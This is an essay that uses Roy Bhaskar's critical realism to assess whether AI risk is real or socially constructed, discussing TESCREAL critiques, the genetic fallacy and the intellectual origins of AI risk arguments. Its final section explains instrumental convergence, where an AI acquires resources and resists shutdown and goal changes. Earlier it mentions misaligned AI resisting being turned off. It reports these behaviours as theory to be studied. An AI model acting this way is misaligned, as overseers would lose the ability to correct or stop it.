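# Critical realism's transitive and intransitive objects as a frame for AI risk

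## The dispute over whether AI risk is real or constructed

AI risk is the possibility that advanced AI systems cause a catastrophe, including by acting against their developers' intentions. Some computer scientists rank it with nuclear war. Their critics, many of them social scientists and ethicists, see it mainly as the product of the small community that talks about it, which has its own donors, vocabulary and stories about the future. The two sides disagree partly about the evidence and partly about what kind of thing a risk is. The philosophy of science may help with the second question. Critical realism, which the British philosopher Roy Bhaskar began in 1975, separates the socially produced materials of knowledge (transitive objects) from the things that the knowledge is about (intransitive objects). Bhaskar was writing about the sciences in general, so applying his distinction to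 AI risk goes beyond what he wrote.

### What the warnings claim

The worry starts with how developers build AI systems. They train a model until it performs well rather than writing out its behaviour line by line, so good performance in training doesn't establish what the system will do in untested settings. Ozy Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, contrasts this with ordinary software, which engineers can turn off and debug when it malfunctions. A "misaligned" AI, one whose aims differ from those its makers intended, would resist being turned off and might drive humanity extinct to prevent it. The argument requires that developers build a very capable system, that its aims come out wrong, that it resists correction, and that it is powerful enough to win. Someone could accept the early claims and still doubt the last.

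Two public warnings in 2023 carried this argument well beyond specialists. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, called for a six-month pause in training the largest models and warned of "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". The Center for AI Safety then gathered signatures for a statement that put extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories of these texts included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most prominent scientists, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who run companies that build the systems. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) traces how the warnings entered politics. Within months, the president of the European Commission repeated the extinction language to the European Parliament. The Center for AI Safety also helped draft a Californian bill on safety testing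 and company liability, which the governor vetoed.

### The community, its stories and TESCREAL

Constructivism about risk holds that social processes produce what counts as a risk. A constructivist studying AI risk therefore asks who talks about it, who pays them and which stories they tell, and there is plenty of material to study. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises a 2024 ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, who observed the AI safety community's forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. Much of the community came out of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to try to work out how to do the most good. The ethnographers described close networks, shared jargon, a heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and a fairly small group with outsized influence on policy. They also saw a danger of monoculture, in which everybody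 comes to reason alike.

Stories about AI risk matter because institutions act on them. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) uses science-studies scholar Sheila Jasanoff's term "sociotechnical imaginaries" for visions of the future that shape agendas, funding and regulation. The vision of a machine apocalypse is one such imaginary, and it can influence funding and law for years before anyone finds out whether it was accurate.

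Bareis and colleagues found something similar in the academic literature. They searched two large databases in September 2024 and read 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk. Many of the papers put dates or probabilities on unprecedented events. One argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, and another gives a 5% chance of human-level AI within a few years. The reviewers think that using such figures makes writers seem objective and implies that action is needed. Almost none of the papers discussed the chips, money and infrastructure that any such AI would need. The reviewers conclude that these futures are closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible trajectories that policymakers should prioritize. This criticism is fair for the 81 papers but weaker for the whole field, because the search excluded blogs, books and commentaries, which the reviewers acknowledge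 dominate the debate.

The best-known constructivist history of AI risk goes by the acronym TESCREAL. Émile P. Torres, a philosopher who used to be a longtermist, coined it while writing a paper with the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, and explained it to general readers in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* (2023). Each letter stands for a movement or a doctrine:

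- Transhumanism is the project of using technology to turn human beings into something better.
- Extropianism was the first organised transhumanist movement, in the late 1980s and early 1990s.
- Singularitarianism centres on the Singularity, a moment when technical progress outruns human comprehension, perhaps because AI systems have begun to improve themselves.
- Cosmism, in the version of the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, looks forward to humans merging with machines and leaving biology behind.
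- Rationalism here means the community around LessWrong, the website that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009 to help people reason better.
- Effective altruism applies much the same methods to ethics.
- Longtermism, which grew out of effective altruism, gives great moral weight to the people who may live in the far future.

Gebru and Torres treat the seven ideologies as one lineage, with many of the same people involved. Yudkowsky was an Extropian before he founded Rationalism. According to Torres, he also helped start the conference through which the AI company DeepMind found its first funding, and longtermists pioneered the field of AI safety. So the people who warned about AI moved in the same circles as those who set out to build it. Torres grants that companies such as Microsoft and Google also want profit, but holds that the ideologies are just as much a part of the explanation for the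 race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with abilities at least as broad as a person's. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute DAIR, traces the lineage back to Anglo-American eugenics and accuses the movement of using the language of "safety" to evade accountability.

The bundle's membership is less clear. The Truthdig article uses "TESCREAList" at one point for a person who endorses most or all of the seven, and at another for anyone with links to more than one. Torres's later post, *skeptical of the tescreal acronym read this*, requires members to believe that people ought to create a posthuman species. Someone who fears AI but wants human beings to stay as they are could count under the "links" definition, through friends or an employer, but not under the later one. Brennan finds the label useful for bringing out assumptions that people in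 Silicon Valley share without noticing, but objects that Torres writes as if anyone who holds one of the beliefs holds them all, when plenty of effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists.

### Three claims and the genetic fallacy

Arguments about where the idea of AI risk came from tend to conflate three claims. The first is that the idea has a social history, in which particular people coined the terms, paid for the research and passed the idea on. The second is that people believe in AI risk because of that history and would not believe in it on the evidence alone. The third is that there is no risk apart from the discourse.

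The historical claim is true, as the mailing lists, institutes and donors prove. Brennan is hostile to the acronym but doesn't dispute the claim.

The explanatory claim is harder to establish, and the TESCREAL material gives it mixed support. Torres includes in the bundle both Yudkowsky, who expects AGI to kill everyone, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks that very unlikely. Their shared intellectual ancestry can explain why both men think AI so important, but not why only one of them expects catastrophe. Torres also describes Hinton and Bengio as having joined the "doomers" from computer science. Tracing the ancestry of these ideas can't establish whether the two adopted the community's arguments or drew their own conclusions from the technology.

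The social history of the concept of AI risk does not show that the risk is unreal. The concept of a pandemic also has a social history. Health ministries, insurers and film studios have helped shape it, and officials argue over when to declare one. Yet a new virus can spread through a population that has no word for it. The inference also fails for a more general reason, which is that disbelief in AI risk has a social history too, in university departments, journals and rivalries over attention and grants. If having such a history made a belief false, then "there is a risk" and "there is no risk" would both be false, which is impossible.

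The mistake here is the genetic fallacy, which is to infer that a belief is true or false from how people came to hold it, when that history has no bearing on whether it is true. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks what speakers say about AI risk into chains of reasoning. Two of the speakers reason that fiction and culture have conditioned people to fear AI, so the fear is cultural "rather than a rational assessment of actual risks". Another traces the discourse to male status anxiety "rather than objective risk assessment". In both cases, "rather than" presupposes that a fear with a cultural source can't also be accurate, and nobody has argued for that. Because these are only a handful of speakers, the study is evidence that some people reason this way, but not that most critics do.

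The fallacy also works in the other direction. A warning isn't true just because a Nobel laureate signed it, although expert opinion is some evidence when the experts have studied the subject. A claim's origins can affect how much a listener should trust the speaker, and a discreditable history may be a good reason to ask for better evidence, but it doesn't show whether that evidence will support the claim.

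Torres does not rely on pedigree alone. Truthdig's *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?* (2023) separates two meanings of "existential risk". In what Torres calls the canonical sense, it is anything that would stop humanity from fulfilling its long-term potential, which for its proponents includes colonising space and creating vast numbers of digital people. Torres rejects this sense because Torres finds the supposed utopia undesirable. In the colloquial sense, existential risk means human extinction. Torres writes that "of course" everyone should care about that, but objects that nobody has given a plausible account of how an AGI could kill every person on Earth. Yudkowsky's airborne bacteria and Bostrom's nanofactories do not persuade Torres, and neither does the reply that a superintelligence would find methods beyond human understanding. Whether or not the objection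 is right, it concerns mechanisms rather than the idea's origins. Gebru and Torres also make a claim about the technology itself. In an abstract that the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces, they argue that engineers can test a system with a specific application for safety but can't properly test an undefined one such as "AGI". Brennan argues that the real disagreement between Torres and the longtermists is "about factual matters", which seems largely correct as far as extinction goes.

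Whether talk of AI risk has bad effects is a separate question from whether the risk is real, since talk about a real danger can distract people from other real dangers. Many critics hold that talk of extinction distracts from the harms AI causes today. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out the premises of this argument, such as that the talk feeds hype and investment and lets companies steer debate towards the future, and disputes them. It argues that technology executives probably owe their prominence to the power and money they already had, and that concern about larger dangers can strengthen the case for regulating now. *AI and the falling sky* (2024) argues that such talk is a distraction and points to the conflicts of interest of the technology leaders who dominate the ethical debate, but it still ends by asking readers to take existential risk seriously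 alongside everything else.

### Weak and strong constructivism

Weak constructivism holds that social processes determine which dangers people notice, name, measure and act on, while the dangers themselves also depend on what the world is like. The best version of this view shows that the choice of definition can change whether an outcome counts as a catastrophe, even when every fact about the machines stays the same. Bostrom once defined an existential risk as anything that would prevent "technological maturity", meaning something close to the greatest feasible economic productivity and control over nature. If AI led to a future in which everyone lived comfortably but technological maturity never came, that would be an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition but not in the colloquial sense. Social processes also affect what evidence exists. Researchers look for the dangers that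 somebody funds them to look for, so a danger that attracts no funding can be nearly absent from the literature. A weak constructivist can accept every result of a laboratory test and still ask why the laboratory ran that test and not another.

Bareis and colleagues belong here, although they write about performance and narrative. They say that nobody can prove or disprove these futures, only judge how plausible they are. But they also ask authors to take account of chip supplies and physical limits, which makes sense only if the world constrains what AI can become. In risk research generally, Taylor-Gooby and Zinn found the two sides drawing closer, with psychologists paying more attention to culture and some sociologists moving towards realism, the view that a danger exists independently of what people say about it.

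Strong constructivism holds that nothing can be said about a risk apart from the social processes that produce it. None of the critics discussed above defends this view about AI, so this paragraph applies an argument from the sociology of risk. The argument is about what "risk" means, and a careful strong constructivist does not deny that data centres exist or that software could shut down a power grid. On a standard definition, a risk is the probability of an adverse event within some period. Somebody has to decide what counts as such an event and choose the period. "Adverse" expresses a value. A probability is an expectation, and for a catastrophe that has never happened there are no past frequencies to check it against. The constructivist concludes that, without these judgements, the machine contains no quantity that a better instrument could measure. On this view, a realist who appeals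 to "the risk itself" has only given another description that depends on the same judgements. The argument has additional support in the case of AI, because talk about superintelligence helped raise money for the companies now trying to build it.

Pointing at a machine does not answer the strong constructivist. A better reply starts with the word "possibility" in the definition of AI risk, which can mean two things. It can mean what people cannot rule out given what they know, and possibility in that sense belongs to the discourse, since it changes whenever somebody learns something. It can also mean what a system is able to do. A model that can break into a company's network presumably could do so the day before anyone tested it. The strong constructivist will reply that "break into" and "able" are words from a human practice, and that the test was a social event that someone had to fund.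 A realist should concede all of that. Bhaskar's distinction is meant to answer the question that remains, which is how knowledge can be entirely a social product and still be knowledge of something that does not depend on being known.

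## Bhaskar's distinction between knowledge and its objects

Bhaskar opens *A Realist Theory of Science* (1975) with what he calls the "central paradox of science": people produce scientific knowledge much as they produce cars, armchairs and books, but that knowledge is about things people did not produce. Scientific work has its own skilled trades, standards and publicists, and its products go out of date. (The passage begins on page 11 of the 2008 Routledge text and on page 21 of other editions.)

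Bhaskar's first example is the specific gravity of mercury, its density divided by that of water, which is about 13.6. Much social history went into that number. People had to think of comparing densities, settle on water as the standard, agree on a temperature and build accurate balances. If chemists had chosen alcohol instead, the figure would be about 17. But once they had chosen the standard, the densities of the two liquids determined the figure, and mercury was just as dense before anyone measured it.

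Bhaskar calls such things intransitive objects. They are the things, structures or mechanisms that knowledge is about, and they do not depend on anyone's knowing them. He also mentions electrolysis and the way light travels, and says that sound would still travel if human beings died out. His general list includes events and possibilities as well as things, which matters for AI risk because the catastrophe hasn't happened. The examples in this passage are all natural, though Bhaskar later adopted a weaker sense of "intransitive" that can cover things people bring about.

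The strong constructivist's argument about risk relied on choices, such as which events to count as adverse, that resemble the chemists' choice of water. The mercury case suggests that people can choose a question without choosing its answer. The parallel is imperfect because density is a property of the metal, whereas a probability may be only someone's expectation. So Bhaskar's distinction probably won't yield a mind-independent probability of AI catastrophe. It may still make sense of the claim that a system has an ability regardless of what anyone expects of it.

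A transitive object is an existing theory, model, metaphor, fact or method from which people make new knowledge. Bhaskar compares transitive objects to Aristotle's material causes, the stuff from which something is made, like the bronze in a statue. Darwin had at least three such materials for his theory of natural selection. He knew that members of a species vary. He knew from pigeon fanciers and farmers that breeders can change a breed by repeatedly choosing the parents. And he had read the political economist Thomas Malthus, who argued that populations tend to outgrow their food supply, so that many of those born die early. Darwin reasoned that scarcity in nature could determine which individuals reproduce, as breeders do on farms.

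Karl Marx told Engels in 1862 that Darwin seemed to have found English society, with its competition and Malthusian struggle, among the beasts and plants. Marx was right about the likeness, but the process Darwin described is mostly too slow for anyone to watch and had been going on for many millions of years before he was born. If the theory is correct, Darwin can't have produced natural selection itself, only the knowledge of it, which he developed from what was available to an English naturalist of his time.

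Bhaskar classes facts as transitive because by "facts" he means results that people have established and that scientists can look up and build on. "The specific gravity of mercury is 13.6" is a fact in this sense, but the heaviness of the metal is not. Transitive objects can also be material, so the distinction is not between mind and matter. A method of staining cells so that they show up under a microscope involves dyes and glass, but it is a transitive object because biologists use it to make knowledge.

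Transitive objects also depend on intransitive ones, but not the other way around. It is easy to imagine a world with intransitive objects and no science, and for most of the past the world was like that, with tides turning and metals conducting electricity. But nobody can imagine a science that starts from nothing, because people make new knowledge out of old knowledge or something like it. William Harvey, for instance, used a hydraulic model to think about the circulation of the blood.

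The distinction alone proves nothing, because a sceptic could accept the vocabulary and reply that the "intransitive object" is one more idea that scientists have. Bhaskar argues that two rival views cannot make sense of what scientists do. Classical empiricism, which he traces to David Hume, treats a causal law as a regular pattern in the events that people experience. Immanuel Kant's transcendental idealism holds that the human mind supplies some of the order that science finds in the world.

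### The arguments from perception and experiment

Bhaskar's arguments are what philosophers call transcendental. Guus Duindam explains in his 2017 critical essay *Bhaskar contra Kant* that such an argument starts from something almost everyone accepts and claims that it would be impossible unless some disputed thing were also true. That makes it more ambitious than the usual case for scientific realism, which is that the success of science would be surprising if its theories were wholly false. Louis Irwin gives a short example in *Glossary*, a beginner's guide to Bhaskar's terms. The theory "Nothing exists" can't be true, because the theory itself would be something that exists.

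The argument from perception uses a scene that Bhaskar took from the philosopher N. R. Hanson. Tycho Brahe and Johannes Kepler stand on a hill at dawn. Tycho thinks that the sun travels round a motionless earth, so he sees the sun come up. Kepler thinks that the earth turns, so he sees the horizon drop away. Bhaskar comments that "we must suppose that there is something they both see". Written out, the argument goes roughly like this:

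1. Two people can see the same thing in different ways, and one person can come to see it differently over time.
2. If they see the same thing in different ways, then there is one thing that they both see.
3. Their experiences differ from each other, so that one thing can't be identical with both experiences.
4. The thing they see therefore exists distinctly from their experiences of it.

If Tycho and Kepler had no common object, they wouldn't disagree, because each would be describing only his own experience. Nobody could correct a mistake by looking again either, since the second look would be at something else. Bhaskar thinks scientific training also depends on a common object, because a student who first sees a blur and later learns to see a cell must be looking at the same slide both times.

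The argument from perception doesn't show that Tycho or Kepler describes the sun correctly, or that every disagreement has a common object. Two people can argue about whether the ghost in the attic is friendly even if there is no ghost. Some critics of the AI risk debate suspect that the parties to it have only a story in common, and the argument can't show that they are wrong. Bhaskar sometimes makes the stronger claim that any perception, even by one observer, requires an independent object. Duindam sets that claim aside and concentrates on the weaker one, reasoning that if the weaker claim fails, so does the stronger.

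Bhaskar relies more on the argument from experiment. It is aimed at Hume's account of causal laws, on which "A causes B" means, more or less, that events like A are always followed by events like B. Bhaskar points out that an experimenter has to do two jobs. One is to set off the mechanism under study, and the other is to keep everything else from interfering with it. Consider a familiar classroom demonstration. In ordinary air a coin falls quickly and a feather drifts. A teacher puts both in a glass tube, pumps out the air and turns the tube over, and they fall together. The regular pattern is there because the teacher pumped. The argument then runs:

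1. In an experiment, a scientist brings about a regular sequence of events that would not otherwise have happened.
2. The scientist does not bring about the causal law that the sequence helps to identify.
3. The law is therefore something other than the regular sequence.
4. Scientists and engineers use the law outside the laboratory, where other causes interfere and the sequence usually doesn't appear.
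5. That practice makes sense only if whatever the law describes goes on working out there.
6. Causal laws therefore describe mechanisms that exist and act whether or not the regular sequence occurs, and whether or not anyone is doing an experiment.

Premise 1 is hard to deny for experiments like this one. Anyone who denies premise 2 has to say that the teacher with the pump makes, or at least helps to make, the law of gravity.

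A follower of Hume can reasonably answer by restating the law to say that a coin and a feather fall together whenever neither air nor anything else interferes. The teacher then creates only another instance of that regularity, which also holds in the garden, even though its condition isn't met there. This avoids the absurd result, but nobody can list everything that "nor anything else" must cover. A magnet near the tube might spoil the demonstration if the coin were steel, and so might static electricity on the feather. Irwin makes a related complaint about determinists, who treat every awkward case as one to which their claim was never meant to apply, and so make the claim true by definition.

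The restated law also has the problem that it covers only cases without interference, so it doesn't apply to a feather drifting across a garden. Gravity is still pulling that feather down, and an engineer who wants to predict its path has to know how much gravity contributes. Bhaskar can say that the pull is the same one that acted in the tube. The Humean seems to need one regularity for gravity plus still air and another for gravity plus wind. The argument from experiment therefore seems to defeat the simple Humean view that a law is just a pattern people observe. It probably doesn't refute more sophisticated Humeans, who treat laws as the most economical summary of everything that ever happens and may be able to account for the single pull that way.

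### Mechanisms, events and experiences

From these arguments Bhaskar draws a picture of the world with three domains. He calls them the real, the actual and the empirical.

| | Real | Actual | Empirical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanisms | yes | no | no |
| Events | yes | yes | no |
| Experiences | yes | yes | yes |

The domains are nested. Everything is in the domain of the real, including people's experiences, which are also events. The domain of the actual contains events but not the mechanisms that produce them. The domain of the empirical contains only what somebody experiences. An earthquake illustrates all three. Slow movement of the earth's plates builds up strain along a fault (a mechanism), the fault slips (an event), and people feel the ground shake (an experience). The strain can build for a century without a slip, and a small slip under the ocean can happen without anyone feeling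 it.

Bhaskar thinks that each of his rivals conflates some of the following: mechanisms, events and experiences. Irwin uses Bhaskar's term "actualism" for the reduction of causal laws to patterns of events. This is Hume's view, and it leaves no room for a mechanism that operates without producing a matching pattern of events. Other philosophers equate events with experiences, so on their view the world contains only what people perceive.

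The argument from experiment relies on three terms for describing causes that can operate without a visible effect. A causal power is what a thing can do because of its structure, whether or not it is doing it. Gunpowder in a sealed keg can explode even if nobody ever lights it. A mechanism is the structure or process by which the power produces its effects, in this case the rapid burning of charcoal and sulphur with oxygen from the saltpetre. A tendency is a causal power that is being exercised, though other causes may block or mask its effect. Irwin mentions a magnet that stops an object from falling while gravity continues to pull on it.

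So a power can go unnoticed because it is idle, because something else blocks its effect, or because nobody is looking when the effect occurs. A lack of visible effects is therefore weaker evidence against a power than it seems. One objection is that this makes powers too easy to claim. Anyone could credit anything with a terrible power that some other cause always blocks, and no observer could tell that power from no power at all. Molière mocked a similar move with a doctor who explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing virtue. Bhaskar's definition offers some protection, since it ties a power to a structure. Someone who claims that gunpowder can explode has to explain what in the powder makes it do so, and ideally identify a setting in which it does.

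Such a setting is usually what Bhaskar calls a closed system. In a closed system, one mechanism is isolated from others, which produces regularities in which B always follows A. In an open system, many mechanisms act together, and A may lead to B one day and C the next. Closed systems rarely occur without human help. The solar system comes close, because the planets move through nearly empty space under one dominant force, and philosophers may have wrongly concluded from it that all causes work so regularly.

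Sealing a system off isn't enough to close it. Closure requires the absence of competing causes, and those can be inside the apparatus. Irwin describes a switch wired to a Geiger counter so that it triggers some large event if and only if the counter shows an even number at a set time. Radioactive decay is random, so the result can vary between runs even if nothing gets in from outside.

In an open system, people can understand a mechanism well and still be unable to say when or whether it will produce its effect. Geologists, for example, can explain earthquakes but can't predict when they will happen. Irwin distinguishes two easily confused kinds of determinism. Bhaskar accepts that every event has a cause, but rejects the idea that the same kind of cause always has the same kind of effect, because something else could have intervened even where nothing did. The interference may also be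 of a quite different kind from the original cause. Irwin notes that the chemistry of water explains why it is a liquid but has very little to do with why so much of it flows to California, where political decisions have diverted the rivers.

### The epistemic fallacy and why fallibilists should be realists

The epistemic fallacy, in Bhaskar's terms, is to treat a statement about what exists as if it were a statement about what people know. Suppose a doctor looks at a clear scan and tells the patient that there is no tumour. The doctor would commit the fallacy by holding that "there is no tumour" *means* that the scan is clear, so that nothing further could be true or false about the patient's body. Taking the scan as good evidence that there is no tumour is not a fallacy, even if the doctor turns out to be wrong. Because the fallacy is a mistake about what a claim means, it can occur even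 when the evidence is excellent.

Irwin pairs the epistemic fallacy with an opposite mistake, which Bhaskar calls the ontic fallacy. A person who commits it treats knowledge as a direct imprint of the world on the mind and forgets the instruments, training and earlier theories that helped produce it. A realist who thinks that a test result needs no interpretation makes this mistake. Irwin adds that the two fallacies tend to occur together in classical empiricism. The empiricist first reduces the world to what people perceive, then treats those perceptions as if they were plain objects in the world.

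The word "possible" makes it easy to commit what Bhaskar calls the epistemic fallacy. In the case of AI, one form of the fallacy is to argue that a system has the power to cause a catastrophe because nobody can rule out that it could. Another is to argue that the system lacks this power because nobody has demonstrated it. Both arguments draw a conclusion about the system from what people know about it. A policy of caution or scepticism is reasonable while the facts are unknown, but adopting one doesn't establish what the system can do.

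Bhaskar uses the distinction to argue that a fallibilist about knowledge must be a realist about things. A fallibilist thinks that any of our beliefs could be wrong, including the well-supported ones. A belief about mercury can be wrong only if mercury can differ from what people believe it to be. If the nature of mercury consisted in what people believe about it, their beliefs might change over time but would be correct on each occasion. So a person who denies that mercury has a nature apart from people's beliefs has made those beliefs infallible, perhaps without noticing. Bhaskar uses this argument to answer critics, who often accuse realists of dogmatically claiming to have the truth and see constructivists as more modest. He replies that people can be modest about their beliefs only if they think there is something to be wrong about.

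The argument works well against anyone who identifies truth with what a community currently believes. It works less well against more careful opponents such as the American philosopher C. S. Peirce, who connected truth with the opinion investigators would agree on if they continued long enough. On a view like his, today's belief about mercury can be wrong because it differs from the one investigators would eventually reach, so we can explain the error without appealing to a nature of mercury that is independent of all possible inquiry. A realist can object that some truths are beyond the reach of any investigation, such as whether it rained on a particular rock one morning ten million years ago. It is also hard to see why investigators should converge on one answer unless something other than their opinions leads them to it. I think these are good replies, but they are additional arguments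 that don't follow from fallibilism alone.

### Duindam's Kantian objection

Kant agreed that people can be wrong about the world, but he still denied that they know it as it is in itself. He held that human minds contribute some of the structure of everything people experience, above all space, time and causation. As Duindam explains, the things people experience in this way are empirically real. People can make discoveries about them, even though these things depend in part on the conditions of human cognition. Things as they are apart from those conditions are transcendentally real, and nobody can know them. Duindam takes Bhaskar's "intransitive" to mean "transcendentally real", and he concludes that Bhaskar's arguments don't show that the things people investigate are real in this sense.

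Duindam agrees that the two astronomers, Tycho and Kepler, must see the same thing, the sun. But the sun can be empirically real. As human beings, they share the conditions of human cognition, and the same reality affects them both, which is enough to explain how they see one thing in two ways. Bhaskar needed to establish an object that is independent of the way human beings in general perceive and think, but the argument establishes only one that is independent of Tycho and Kepler individually.

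Duindam uses the philosopher Stephen Clarke's summary of the argument from experiment. According to this summary, people find it intelligible to apply explanations from the laboratory to the world outside, and they couldn't unless causal powers existed and universal laws governed them. The argument concludes that such powers and laws exist. Bhaskar thinks Kant can't account for this practice. If human minds imposed the order on experience, he argues, all experience would be orderly, and people wouldn't need to set up a closed system and apply the result outside it.

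Duindam replies that this reasoning is backwards. Applying a laboratory result elsewhere means assuming that the same laws hold outside the laboratory, even where other mechanisms obscure them. This is the same as assuming that all experience is orderly. That order might come from the human mind or from things in themselves, and the experiment can't show which.

Experiments would still be useful if the mind supplied the order in nature, because nobody imposes that order consciously. In Duindam's example, someone notices that sparks and wood are often followed by flames and concludes that sparks and wood cause fire. According to Kant, the concept of a cause comes from the mind, but this particular claim may be false. The person tries wet wood, gets no fire and changes the claim to one about dry wood. Nobody could have learned that from Kant's theory in advance. *Bhaskar contra Kant* also points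 out a misreading by Bhaskar, who writes as if Kantians considered causal mechanisms figments of the imagination. Kantians think these mechanisms exist and disagree with him only about whether they are empirically or transcendentally real.

Francis Roberts, whom Bhaskar taught in the 1970s and who helped with the index of the book's second edition, replied in the comments beneath Duindam's essay. He thinks Duindam has misunderstood the difference between closed and open systems. Roberts says that experience is orderly in both, and that Bhaskar would have agreed. In the laboratory B always follows A, while outside it A may be followed by B, C, D or E, and scientists need the laboratory to find out which of these belongs to the mechanism they are studying. This is a good account of why people do experiments, but it does little to defend Bhaskar against Kant, because a Kantian can accept all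 of it. Roberts also gives up the contrast on which Bhaskar's argument against Kant relied when he agrees that experience has to be orderly in open systems too.

A more promising reply starts with the experimenter's body. Bhaskar describes experimenters as people who change the course of nature. The teacher uses an arm and a pump to remove air from the tube, and the coin and the feather then fall differently. Thinking about the air differently would not have affected how they fell. An experimenter is therefore one cause among others, and can act on mechanisms only because those mechanisms already exist. It seems strange to say that the causal order depends on human minds when humans can get results only by working within it. It seems stranger still given that humans, including their minds, are the product of causes that operated long before humans existed.

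I doubt that this refutes Kant, who had considered embodied people and the distant past. For him, the arm, the pump and the air belong to the empirically real world, and so do the causal relations between them. He can agree that there were volcanoes before there were people, and add that "before" is part of the structure that minds contribute. This addition is consistent, though many readers find it hard to believe, and no experiment could show it to be false, because every experiment takes place inside the world Kant is describing.

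The reply is much stronger against a different opponent, who says that the order in nature comes from a particular community's theories or vocabulary. An experimenter can set up the apparatus confidently, with the whole field in agreement, and still get a result that nobody expected or wanted. Kant can explain this because the framework he attributes to the mind is very general and shared by all human beings. Someone who attributes the causal order to one group's way of talking has trouble explaining it, because the group should then be able to get the result it prefers by changing how it talks. So Duindam's objection does not help a strong constructivist about AI risk. If Kant is right, the causal powers of a computer system depend on human cognition just as the sun does, and they are the same for people who fear the system and people who think the fear absurd.

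### If the transcendental argument fails

Another reason for caution about the argument from experiment doesn't depend on Kant's particular doctrines. In Clarke's summary, the argument moves from premises about what people find intelligible to a conclusion about what exists. The philosopher Barry Stroud pointed out in 1968 that transcendental arguments tend to have a gap at this step. This one may show that people have to *believe* in causal powers for their practice to make sense to them, without showing that such powers exist. Many practices that rested on mistakes, such as consulting an oracle, made sense to the people who engaged in them.

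Bhaskar can close some of the gap by pointing out that laboratory results, unlike the oracle's advice, usually work when people apply them elsewhere. But he is then arguing only that real mechanisms are the best explanation of this success. That argument is respectable but less ambitious than a transcendental one, because he no longer claims that science would be impossible without such mechanisms. He also gives up the universal laws in Clarke's conclusion, because a mechanism can explain why a result holds in many places without holding everywhere.

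The distinction between transitive and intransitive objects doesn't depend on the grander argument. Anyone who thinks that Darwin's theory has a history and that natural selection was going on before Darwin already uses it. Kantians can use it too, if they take "intransitive" to mean independent of what any person or community believes, and leave open whether it also means independent of human cognition as such. Roberts suggests that a broader transcendental argument could support the distinction even for societies without formal experiments, such as Aristotle's Athens, but he doesn't give one. The warning against the epistemic fallacy also applies on this weaker reading, because people can still confuse what they currently know about a thing with what the thing is like. That is a mistake on Kant's view as much as on Bhaskar's. Knowing that the two are different isn't enough to decide which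 of two theories is better, and Bhaskar leaves that decision to what he calls judgemental rationality.

Unlike the transcendental argument, the explanatory argument can be stronger for some mechanisms than for others, so realists have to argue for each mechanism separately. Physicists' results about gravity have held up in bridges, tides and spacecraft, so the case for a mechanism behind them is about as strong as such cases get. In parts of psychology, effects found in one laboratory often fail to appear in the next, so the case for a single stable mechanism is weak.

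That probably matters little for AI risk. Even a perfect proof that science requires causal powers would not show which powers a given AI system has. Whether a model can break into a company's network depends on the model and the network, and people have to find out by testing it. They then need some reason to think the model could do the same outside the test, where other causes are not held back.

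## What the history of AI risk ideas can and cannot show

Writers described machines that escape human control long before any machine could, so they must have made the idea from something other than observations of such machines. Bhaskar asked what materials Darwin used to make the theory of natural selection. The same question works just as well for AI risk, though Bhaskar never applied it there, and much of the answer is documented.

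### Where the idea came from

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good published a paper on what he called ultraintelligent machines, which would far surpass any human being at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, and that one a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and was mostly in favour of it. His paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine soon. He raises the danger only as a proviso, when he says the machine would be the last invention people needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

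According to Grba's *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025), a critical overview of speculation about AI, the mathematician John von Neumann had considered runaway machine improvement in the mid-1940s and rejected it. Later the roboticist Hans Moravec, the computer scientist Ray Kurzweil and Vernor Vinge, a software researcher and science fiction writer, extended Good's explosion into the Singularity. Grba thinks fiction has shaped what engineers find natural to expect, and mentions college courses that use it to teach AI. An essay from the Social Science Research Council compares stories about AI with Jewish and Christian writings on the end of the world, because in both a time of upheaval comes before a paradise.

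One evolutionary analogy for AI risk compares training with natural selection, which favoured people who left many descendants but produced people who use contraception. A trained system might likewise end up pursuing something other than what its training rewarded. Grba attributes a cruder analogy to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that intelligent machines will try to dominate because natural selection made intelligent animals do so. This seems to be a misreading, because Bostrom's main argument draws on economics and applies equally to a machine with no evolutionary past.

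Those materials are the mathematics of expected utility, which von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out in the 1940s as an account of rational choice. An agent gives each outcome a number, its utility. For each action, it multiplies the utility of every outcome by the probability that the action leads to it, then adds up the results. It picks the action with the highest total. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro asked what an AI system would do if it chose this way, and in 2012 Bostrom generalised the answer.

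A film can make a catastrophe easy to picture without giving anyone a reason to expect it. Utility theory, by contrast, provides premises and a conclusion, so a reader can check whether the conclusion follows, regardless of who wrote them.

### Instrumental convergence

Omohundro's conclusion is now called instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would seek similar means, such as resources. *Institutional AI* (2026) gives the example of a system whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi. More computers would let it calculate more digits, so it has a reason to acquire them. It can't calculate any digits while switched off, so it has a reason to prevent that. It also has a reason to stop anyone from changing its goal, because with a different goal it would calculate fewer digits. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) lists these sub-goals along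 with greater efficiency, and notes that nobody has to program any of them in.

The economic origin is still visible in the vocabulary. *Institutional AI* lists "rational economic behavior" among the convergent goals. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) gives Omohundro's definition of self-improvement, in which a system redesigns itself to use its resources better to serve its expected utility.

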